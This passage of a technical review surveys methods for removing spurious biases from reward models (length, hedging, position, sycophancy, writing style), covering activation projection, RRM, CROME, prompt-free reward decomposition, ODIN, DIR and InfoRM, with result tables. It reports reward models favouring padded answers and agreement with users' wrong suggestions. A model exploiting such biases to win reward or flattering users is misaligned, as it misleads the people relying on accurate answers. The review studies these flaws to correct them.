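| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |

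DeBERTa scored at chance on concise answers, so its 83.7% on verbose ones came from rewarding length. Projection removed that advantage, leaving the model unable to distinguish correct from incorrect answers on these problems. The four newer models had the opposite bias, losing between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer was verbose rather than concise. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Projection closed most of the gap for three of the four models. The improvement for the fourth, Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B, was not statistically significant.

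A small penalty for padding would be reasonable when both solutions are correct. Here the penalty was large enough that wrong solutions scored higher than padded correct ones. That is harder to defend, although part of the penalty would be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes. The overcorrection is also easy to miss, because the four newer models' scores had almost no within-prompt correlation with length on unpadded GSM8K solutions.

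### Hedging and stated confidence

For hedging, each pair of examples contains the same question and answer, but one version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other states the answer directly. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at scoring it above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time, far below chance.

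Projection raised that figure to 68.1%. Across the five models, the average penalty for hedging a correct answer nearly vanished, ending between −3.6 and 1.8 points. But Fein and colleagues think a capable reward model should score a direct correct answer above a hedged one, and projection also weakened this preference. On questions they judged correctly, the four newer models favored the direct answer in 85% to 100% of cases before projection, depending on the dataset, and in only 55% to 77% afterward. The remaining preference did depend on the models' competence, since for every model and dataset the direct version won more often on questions the model had judged correctly than on those it had judged wrongly.

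A related experiment varied $\alpha$. The researchers appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They measured the correlation between that label and whether the model had initially picked the correct answer. In a well-calibrated model, high confidence should go with correct judgements.

| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
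|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |

For Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B, full projection ($\alpha = 1$) raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386, but $\alpha = 1.5$ lowered it to 0.008. The two Llama-based models did best at $\alpha = 0.5$ and lost most of their calibration at 1. Fein and colleagues suggest that in models with little bias towards confident statements, the confidence direction also carries information about correctness, which full projection removes. Besides naming the feature, someone therefore has to choose $\alpha$ for each reward model, and choosing it by calibration requires questions with known answers.

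The same survey found that all five reward models score a correct answer differently depending on where it appears in a list of options. DeBERTa was the most affected, and projection cut the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points on multiple-choice mathematics. Projection barely changed the standard deviation for Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 7.6 to 7.7 points.

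### Side effects on accuracy and selection

Projecting out length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing length, position, hedging and stated confidence together gave the same result. No model lost more than 2.4 points from any of these projections. These small losses are better evidence that projection has little effect on accuracy than the test Fein and colleagues use to call the corrected models statistically non-inferior. The test allows a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so a reward model could drop from first place to fifth and still pass.

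Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the gaps between scores change a lot. For one Skywork model, projecting out hedging cut the average gap between better and worse responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by about 0.1 points. Such a change doesn't affect best-of-N if the order stays the same, but it does affect reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant is equivalent to dividing the drift penalty's coefficient $\beta$ by that constant. Gaps a quarter of the size would therefore act roughly like a penalty four times as strong, and anyone training on the corrected scores would need to retune $\beta$.

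Fein and colleagues used new length probes for the best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval because they found that the choice of examples matters for open-ended requests. For each of 293 prompts, they compared the two longest of 64 sampled responses with the two shortest. On 512 other prompts, the average absolute within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The responses picked after the correction had a length-controlled win rate over the original picks of between 51.5% and 54.4% for four reward models, but 46.2% for Llama-3.1-8B RB2.

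That last model had slightly favoured shorter responses, and its picks got worse when projection removed this tendency. This may be because the long and short responses in this test were not rewrites of each other. They could also differ in completeness or in how much they rambled, so the probe could have picked up quality along with length.

On GSM8K, projection raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%; none of the newer reward models changed by more than 0.2 points. Projection also avoided the new length biases that score calibration introduced on the same problems.

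### Agreement with the user

The method fails on sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question. They kept only questions that the reward model judged correctly without the suggestion, so an inability to judge the question could not explain a switch to the user's wrong answer.

| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a correct suggestion |
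|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |

Ideally, a model would agree with 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of correct ones. In cases they could otherwise judge correctly, all five models agreed with roughly 24% to 63% of wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions also led DeBERTa to make errors, and it agreed with them no more often than with wrong ones.

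The researchers built the sycophancy probe by contrasting responses that gave the user's suggested answer with those that gave a different one. The results on BigBench, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks, show the problem. The second column covers questions that the reward model judged correctly on its own, where agreeing with a wrong suggestion does harm. The third covers questions it judged wrongly, where agreeing with a correct suggestion helps.

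| Reward model | Harmful agreement, before → after projection | Helpful agreement, before → after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |

Harmful agreement fell for all four models, but helpful agreement fell further. On the mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B RB2 got worse on both measures, with harmful agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement falling from 96.3% to 27.6%. The probe captures agreement in general, whether or not the user is right. The trade-off on BigBench might still be worthwhile for a reward model that rarely errs by itself if its users are often mistaken, but the method removes helpful agreement along with the bias. Grounding also has trouble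 with this case because the user's opinion is part of the prompt.

### Which biases a single direction can capture

Fein and colleagues divide biases into low-complexity ones (length, hedging and position), which a linear projection can largely remove, and high-complexity ones (sycophancy and sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models), which resist it. Because this division mainly reflects how well projection worked on each bias, they looked for independent support in the activations. They trained a linear classifier to tell two groups of responses apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random response from one group above a random response from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

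| Bias | AUC of first classifier, range over five models | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy (harmful against helpful agreement) | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The results for length and hedging fit the theory well, apart from Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B, where a value of 0.77 after one removal suggests that the model stores length along several directions. Sycophancy also fits, because harmful and helpful agreement look much alike in the final layer, which leaves little for a projection to separate. The evidence on style is weaker, so this test doesn't clearly separate the two classes. Removing one direction brought detection of style close to chance, just as it did for hedging, and for two reward models position was no easier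 to detect than style before any removal.

It is also uncertain how much of the style effect is a bias. The researchers measured how much more probability one language model assigns to a response than a panel of nine others does, then correlated this with the reward. Average absolute correlations were only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The reward models may favor Qwen's phrasing, or Qwen may assign more probability to good answers than the other models do, since the correlation does not control for quality. The correlation also pools responses to 2,400 prompts, so differences between prompts can affect it.

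### Intervening in earlier layers

The final layer may be too late to correct sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computed difference-of-means directions for justified and sycophantic agreement at every layer of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a chat model. The two directions were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07), but they became somewhat more similar again from layer 30. Adding the sycophantic direction to the activations increased sycophantic agreement with little effect on justified agreement.

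Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a user's stated opinion enters the activations early and biases which answer the model then retrieves. If reward models work similarly, a projection at the final layer would act after the opinion has already influenced which answer the model judges to be right. Both studies examined models that write answers, so a projection in a reward model's middle layers is promising as an experiment but not yet established as a remedy.

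Edits to earlier layers can do more damage, because every later layer builds on the altered activations. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computed the average difference in activations between markdown and plain-text versions of the same responses, then subtracted it in early layers. Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 66.5–70.5% to 47.6–59.5%. This edit is cruder than a projection, since it subtracts the same amount whether or not a response contains markdown. With a linear reward head, the same subtraction at the final layer would lower every score equally and change no ranking.

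Sun and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to markdown. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the Hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate formatting, and fell by 5.1 points on the Easy split. When the two answers had the same formatting, accuracy changed by only about a point, so the models kept most of their ability to score content.

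*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* finds the neurons whose activity correlates most with its five style features and fixes them at their median values. These neurons are mostly in early layers and make up under 2% of the total. The method avoids the large losses on the Easy split that score calibration caused, but it leaves most of the style bias in place. Accuracy on the Hard split rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX.

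## Training data that makes the score depend on the prompt

Corrections to scores and activations both begin with a named feature. The argument for grounding is that this will always leave something out:

1. Nobody can list every spurious feature in advance.
2. What spurious features have in common is that a reader could detect them from the response alone, without seeing the prompt.
3. A reward model whose score depends on how the response relates to the prompt should therefore drop them all together.

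### Why the list is never complete

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RRM* that developers can adjust for a few common features but cannot observe all of them. The list of known features is already long. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 13 ways a bad answer can earn a high score, and found severe failures on some of the 13.

Other features would be hard to guess in advance. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets. For each pair of responses, they compared how strongly the reward model favoured the human choice with and without that pair in its training data. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, one of the best predictors of this difference was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned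 to give higher scores to the style of certain language models, and they had to memorise the pairs in which people had chosen the other response. This preference is only partly spurious, because people tended to prefer the same language models, but it misleads whenever a usually good model writes a bad answer.

In the second dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics that might explain the result. They conclude that the reward models were memorising a trait of this group. Few people would have thought to include recruitment wave in a list of biases. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish what the models compute internally.

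The claim that spurious features are visible in the response alone fits length, markdown and a language model's house style. It fits the recruitment effect less well, because Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward models learned it from the users' prompts as well as their preferences.

A reward model can depend heavily on the prompt and still reward padding, for example if it gives ten points for staying on topic and one point per hundred words. To prevent this, the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt also has to shrink, so it is useful to measure that part.

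### Measuring what a score takes from the prompt

The simplest way to test whether a reward model's scores depend on the prompt is to change the prompt and keep the responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, using response pairs from two of its training datasets. When they replaced each prompt with random others, the gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred around their original values. A model like this might score a careful answer about photosynthesis 3 points above a careless one even when the question is about tax. Most response pairs appear with only one prompt in the training data, so training rarely corrects this.

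Some of the reward gap should remain after swapping the prompt, because a false statement is false and garbled text is hard to read under any prompt. The prompt-free reward therefore includes some real quality along with the spurious features, so a large prompt-free gap is a warning sign of bias but doesn't prove it.

Mao and colleagues write the score as the sum of a prompt-related reward $r_1$ and a prompt-free reward $r_2$:

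$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

The gap between two responses splits in the same way, into $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$. Many splits would add up to the right total, so the definition needs another condition. Mao and colleagues choose the value of $\Delta r_2$ that leaves the model with no overall preference between the two responses once it has been subtracted:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1, y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

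The average runs over prompts that could have led to these two responses. Suppose the gap is 4 under the real prompt and 2, 2 and 0 under three others, and all four prompts count equally. Subtracting 2 from each gap leaves 2, 0, 0 and −2, which correspond to predicted preferences of 88%, 50%, 50% and 12%. These average 50%, so the prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related gap under the real prompt is 4 − 2 = 2.

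The 50% condition comes from information theory. Mao and colleagues require that preference labels drawn from the prompt-related part carry no information about the model's average preference over prompts. They also require these labels to be as unpredictable as possible across the dataset. Without this second requirement, an absurd split would qualify, in which the prompt-related gap is infinite everywhere and every label is the same. They prove that the 50% condition gives an optimal solution.

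A binary search can find $\Delta r_2$ without an additional model, because the average on the left falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises. The search guesses a value, checks whether the average is above or below 50%, and halves the range until it is narrow enough.

Mao and colleagues give an example where a simpler method, averaging each response's score over prompts, fails. One response scores 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the other scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 everywhere else. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second wins on 99.9% of prompts. The sigmoid avoids this by limiting how much any one prompt can contribute.

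The estimate depends heavily on each prompt's weight, which reflects how likely that prompt is to have produced the two responses. If a language model with accessible parameters wrote the responses, Mao and colleagues can calculate the weights from its token probabilities. Otherwise, they give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other prompts. In the example above, giving the real prompt 90% of the weight raises the prompt-free gap from 2 to about 3.8 and leaves a prompt-related gap of only 0.2. At 100%, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, which Mao and colleagues call a pessimistic estimate.

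Exact weights would often come close to that extreme, because a question about tax would almost never produce two answers about photosynthesis. The estimates are therefore better for comparing training pairs with one another than for measuring what share of a score comes from the prompt. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that real reward models may not split into a sum, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

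### Choosing pairs that the response alone does not settle

Mao and colleagues use the estimate to decide which pairs to train on at each step. They calculate the prompt-free gap for each pair, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, and sort the pairs into a low group and a high group. The reward model trains on the low group. Pairs in the high group return to the pool and get a limited number of further chances to be selected, since their gaps will change as the model changes.

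A large prompt-free gap means the model already scores the chosen response higher whatever the prompt, so training on that pair would mostly strengthen an existing preference. A negative gap means the model prefers the rejected response when judging by the responses alone. To fit such a pair, the model must weaken that preference or make more use of the prompt, and either would help. Mislabelled pairs can also have negative gaps, so the method risks emphasising them too.

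Mao and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets they built from SHP, a public preference dataset, using a reward model with 1 billion parameters. In the first dataset, the longer response won 80% of the pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for pairs where the longer response had won and fell for the others, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. Prioritising pairs kept the prompt-free gaps close to zero while the prompt-related gaps grew. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

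In the second dataset, the preferred response in a pair could change with the prompt. For a random half of the data, Mao and colleagues added a copy of each pair with the winner and loser swapped. The copy's prompt also asked for the shortest possible response if the original winner was longer, and for the longest possible response otherwise. A model whose scores depend on the prompt can fit both versions.

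Ordinary training on this mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench, against 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. Prioritisation raised the score to 51.6%, but Mao and colleagues explain that it did so by favouring the original pairs over the reversed copies. The result is therefore better evidence that the method avoids pairs that would distort the reward model than that it teaches the model to follow the prompt's instructions.

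The gains were larger with ordinary data. On 300,000 pairs from a mixture of public preference datasets, prioritisation raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral-7B. The length-controlled win rate of a language model trained with DPO on the reward model's choices also rose, from 30.5% to 40.6%. These are averages of three runs that mostly varied by one to three points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gains. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from measuring the prompt-free gap. Mao and colleagues compared prioritisation with ordinary training and RRM, so concentrating on pairs with a small total gap might have achieved part of the improvement.

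### Adding responses from other prompts

RRM, short for "robust reward model", adds new training pairs. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues borrow the chosen and rejected responses to two other prompts. With the prompt's own two responses, this makes six responses and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair. Eight pair one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response is labeled the winner. The other six pair two borrowed responses and are labeled ties.

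Liu and colleagues rank even a rejected response above one that was preferred for a different prompt, because they assume that a rejected response is usually still an acceptable attempt to answer the question. Once responses from other prompts are added, the lower-ranked responses, like the higher-ranked ones, are often long and often contain bold text and stock phrases.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted preference was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. By these figures, the ordinary model was off by that much on about a third of the new pairs it scored, although the right label depended only on which responses were on topic.

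Their reward model, based on Gemma-2-9B, doesn't give each response a separate score. It reads both responses together and predicts which is better.

| | Ordinary training | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Length-controlled win rate, DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Length-controlled win rate, best-of-64 | 40.5% | 62.8% |
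| Mean length in characters, best-of-64 | 2,992 | 1,770 |

The language models' answers improved greatly. Accuracy on reasoning fell, though, and Liu and colleagues suggest that response-only features are less of a problem in mathematics and code. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found that using responses from other prompts was effective. In Mao and colleagues' tests, prioritisation beat RRM by about five points on RewardBench, but the two were about equal when used for DPO.

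These results don't show how much of RRM's gain comes from using the prompt. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs. In the expanded data, lengths were much more balanced, and chosen responses were slightly shorter on average. The filter probably contributed to this by keeping pairs in which a long borrowed response misled the ordinary model. RRM may therefore work partly by balancing lengths, as Singhal and colleagues tried to do, but without discarding data.

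A test with a planted feature more directly supports the claim that no list is necessary. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the original data, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM. They then added the same phrase to a random share of the responses in a best-of-N test. The ordinary model picked responses with the phrase more often than RRM did, although nothing in RRM's method is specific to the phrase.

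The tied pairs contributed little. Removing them lowered the length-controlled win rate after DPO from 52.5% to 51.7% and raised the MT-Bench score from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of the benefit seems to come from the pairs in which an off-topic response loses.

### Editing responses along the qualities that matter

An off-topic response is often easy to recognise from its vocabulary alone, so beating one teaches a reward model little about which of two relevant answers is better. CROME, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds finer comparisons:

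1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a good answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites a response to be better or worse on one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins.
3. Some pairs, both original and edited, also appear with an unrelated prompt, and the label there is a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model checks the new pairs, and only those it gets wrong or finds uncertain join the training data.

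Pairs with a winner use the Bradley–Terry loss. For ties, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when either response leads by 2 points.

To see how the two methods differ, suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Answer A, the winner, has 120 words and says to boil vinegar and water, wait an hour and rinse twice. Answer B, the loser, has 50 words and leaves out the rinsing. Two responses to other prompts are also available: C, a 300-word explanation of compound interest with headings, and D, a 200-word cover letter.

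| Source of pair | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | Kettle | A and B | A wins |
| RRM | Kettle | A and C | A wins |
| RRM | Kettle | B and C | B wins |
| RRM | Kettle | C and D | Tie |
| CROME | Kettle | A, and A without the rinsing step | A wins |
| CROME | Kettle | B with a rinsing step added, and B | Edited B wins |
| CROME | Capital of Peru | A and B | Tie |
| CROME | Capital of Peru | A, and A without the rinsing step | Tie |

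The longer response wins in the original pair and in both of CROME's edited pairs, so training on these pairs alone would encourage the reward model to prefer longer responses. RRM counters this by adding a pair in which the 50-word answer B beats the 300-word response C. CROME counters it by showing the same extra text under a question about Peru, where the rinsing step is useless and gets no credit.

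Neither method fully rules out a reward for length. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to every off-topic response, and gives every on-topic response 5 points plus 1 point per 100 words. This model gets every row of the table right and still prefers a padded answer about kettles to a concise one. Swapping the prompt wouldn't expose the bias either, because the length bonus disappears when the response is off topic. Liu and colleagues say that their data remove the influence of response-only features on the preference, but this model fits the data. RRM's much shorter outputs suggest that training doesn't usually produce such a model.

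Excluding the rule requires pairs in which both responses are on topic and equally good but differ in style. Srivastava and colleagues tested a version of this by rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the two a tie. CROME with these pairs did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings survive changes that leave the meaning intact. CROME with ties under unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench. Every version with ties outperformed the edited pairs alone. The on-topic ties depend on the rewriter matching the content exactly, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't always succeed.

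CROME raised the RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5%, two points more than RRM. It raised the accuracy of a model that reads both responses together from 81.2% to 87.8%. In a best-of-32 test judged by GPT-4, CROME's pick beat the ordinary reward model's pick on 45% of prompts, lost on 22%, and tied on the rest.

Part of this gain may come from the editing model's knowledge. For the main results, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model than the reward model's base, identified the qualities and wrote the edits. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B was used instead, RewardBench accuracy for the second kind of reward model fell from 87.8% to 85.2%. This is still well above ordinary training, but the drop suggests that the reward model also learns the editing model's judgement of what makes an answer good. CROME uses a list of wanted features instead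 of unwanted ones, and it depends on the language model that writes that list.

Srivastava and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason not to name spurious features. In an idealised model, the error in learning what matters grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a relevant quality never changes a spurious feature. Length breaks this assumption, since adding the rinsing step makes the answer both more complete and longer. Srivastava and colleagues add ties partly because of this problem.

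### Edited pairs that still name length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use edited training pairs to target length directly rather than to ground scores in the prompt. They sort responses into five length bands and create two kinds of variant. One keeps the meaning but changes the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. The other keeps the length but changes the content, for example by replacing correct information.

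The first kind is used to diagnose bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues rewrite A at B's length and B at A's length, several times each, and count how often the preference reverses. If it reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they attribute the original preference to length and add a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. Further pairs teach the model to prefer A to an equally long version with worse content.

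This comparison is more precise than one with a random response from another prompt, and it directly tests whether length changed the ranking. Kim and colleagues report less length bias and more concise outputs. But the method assumes that any preference between two responses of equal length reflects their content. If the reward model scores B higher for its bullet points, the new label would reinforce that preference. Shortening A may also remove something useful, so B could deserve to win even if the original judgement had no length bias. Because the prompt stays the same, the pairs train the model to ignore length but not to base its scores more on the prompt.

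### When the same response should win or lose

If a score depends on the prompt, the ranking of a fixed set of responses should change when the prompt asks for something different. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 1,097 items. Each item has four responses to the same task, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, language models wrote a prompt that should make it the best of the four, and two rewordings of that prompt. In one item, the task is to define "armed robbery". A terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one fits a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

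A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right, barring ties, because every pair of responses appears under two opposing prompts and a fixed ranking can be right under only one of them. It would also pick the best of four responses exactly 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests of projection, had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 models tested, at 69.97%. It picked the best of four 49.16% of the time, and no model exceeded 49.27%. The Skywork model gave the same full ranking under all three wordings of a prompt in only 58% of cases.

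So the best reward models do use the prompt, but they often misjudge which response fits it. RMGAP tests only one kind of fit, since its reasoning items vary in style but not in correctness. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people checked a random 20% of the items, so some of the reward models' errors may reflect debatable labels. Zhou and Li did not test whether reward models that score higher on RMGAP train better language models.

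The benchmark shows that a global penalty on length or style can correct some wrong rankings but not others, because it changes the gap between two responses by the same amount under every prompt. Suppose a reward model scores the terse definition 3 points above the long one for the legal request and 1 point above it for the workshop. The gap changes in the right direction between prompts, but the model favours terse answers too much. Taking 2 points off the terse answer's lead leaves it 1 point ahead for the legal request and 1 point behind for the workshop, so both rankings are right. Mao and colleagues' formula also gives a prompt-free gap of 2 points if the two prompts count equally.

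If the gap were 2 points under both prompts, no penalty could make both rankings right. The model would have to learn to tell the two requests apart. A penalty can therefore remove a reward model's general preference for one style, but it cannot make the model's scores depend on the prompt. Unlike ordinary use, RMGAP gives equal weight to requests that call for different styles. If most users want short answers, a general preference for short answers will usually be right, but it will be wrong for those who ask for detail.

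## Splitting the learned representation into parts to keep and parts to discard

Unlike grounding through data, the methods in this section leave the training pairs unchanged. They divide the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response into information that the score may use and information that it may not. Some need a label for the unwanted feature, while others use only the preference labels.

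### Naming the feature to discard

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two output heads that read the same activations, one for length and one for quality. The heads are trained so that the sum of their outputs predicts which response people preferred. Further loss terms train the length head's output to correlate with the response's length and penalise any correlation between length and the quality head's output. After training, developers discard the length head and use the quality head to score responses.

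The correlation in ODIN's penalty measures only straight-line relations. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a curved one: scores rose almost in a straight line with length for short responses, more slowly for medium ones, and erratically for long ones. Their method learns the curve and then removes it:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
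2. Train a small network that sees only a response's length to predict the reward model's score.
3. Continue training the reward model on preferences, with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs of dialogue responses and split the test pairs by which response was longer. The longer response was preferred in 58% of the test pairs. The last column below averages the accuracies of the two groups, which gives the accuracy on a test set balanced by length.

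| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | All pairs | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Bias fitting | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% | 69.3% |

Bias fitting closed most of the gap between the groups, while ODIN barely narrowed it. But the last column hardly changes, so bias fitting raised accuracy in one group and lowered it in the other without making the model more accurate overall. This can still be useful, because training a language model on these scores rewards it less for padding its answers. Zhao and colleagues report higher length-controlled win rates and shorter answers with both best-of-8 and DPO.

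Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, extend the idea to any feature that can label a pair. For length, the label $b$ records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. Their method, DIR, has the objective

$$\max\; I(\text{predicted preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\, b)$$

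$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when they are independent. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss raises the first term. To lower the second, a small classifier predicts $b$ from the difference between the two responses' activations, and the reward model learns activations for which the classifier does no better on a pair's true label than on labels taken from other pairs. Like projection in a finished model, this removes information about a named feature from the activations, but it happens during training and can also remove nonlinear relations.

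DIR modestly reduced the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, from 0.533 for an ordinary reward model to 0.468. Both figures pool responses across prompts, so they can misstate the bias within prompts. After PPO with DIR's scores, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, and its answers on a separate chat benchmark shrank from 754 to 679 tokens. About three-quarters of the benchmark gain came from one trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, so the average is weak evidence about general ability.

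### Limiting information without naming a feature

InfoRM, from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, needs only preference labels. It computes the score from a compressed representation $S$ of the input $X$, which is the prompt and response joined together. With $Y$ as the preference label, the objective is

$$\max\; I(S;Y) \;-\; \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

The first term rewards $S$ for predicting the label. The second charges for everything else that $S$ reveals about the input, at a price set by $\beta$. Neither can be computed directly, so training maximises a lower bound:

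$$\log \sigma(\text{gap}) \;-\; \beta \sum_{x \in \{x_w,\, x_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. In the second part, $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the prompt joined with the chosen and the rejected response. For each, the model outputs a mean and a spread for every number in $S$, then draws the numbers at random. A number with mean 0 and spread 1 for every response adds no penalty and carries no information about the response. One with mean 2 and spread 0.5 adds a penalty of about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because its value now helps distinguish this response from others.

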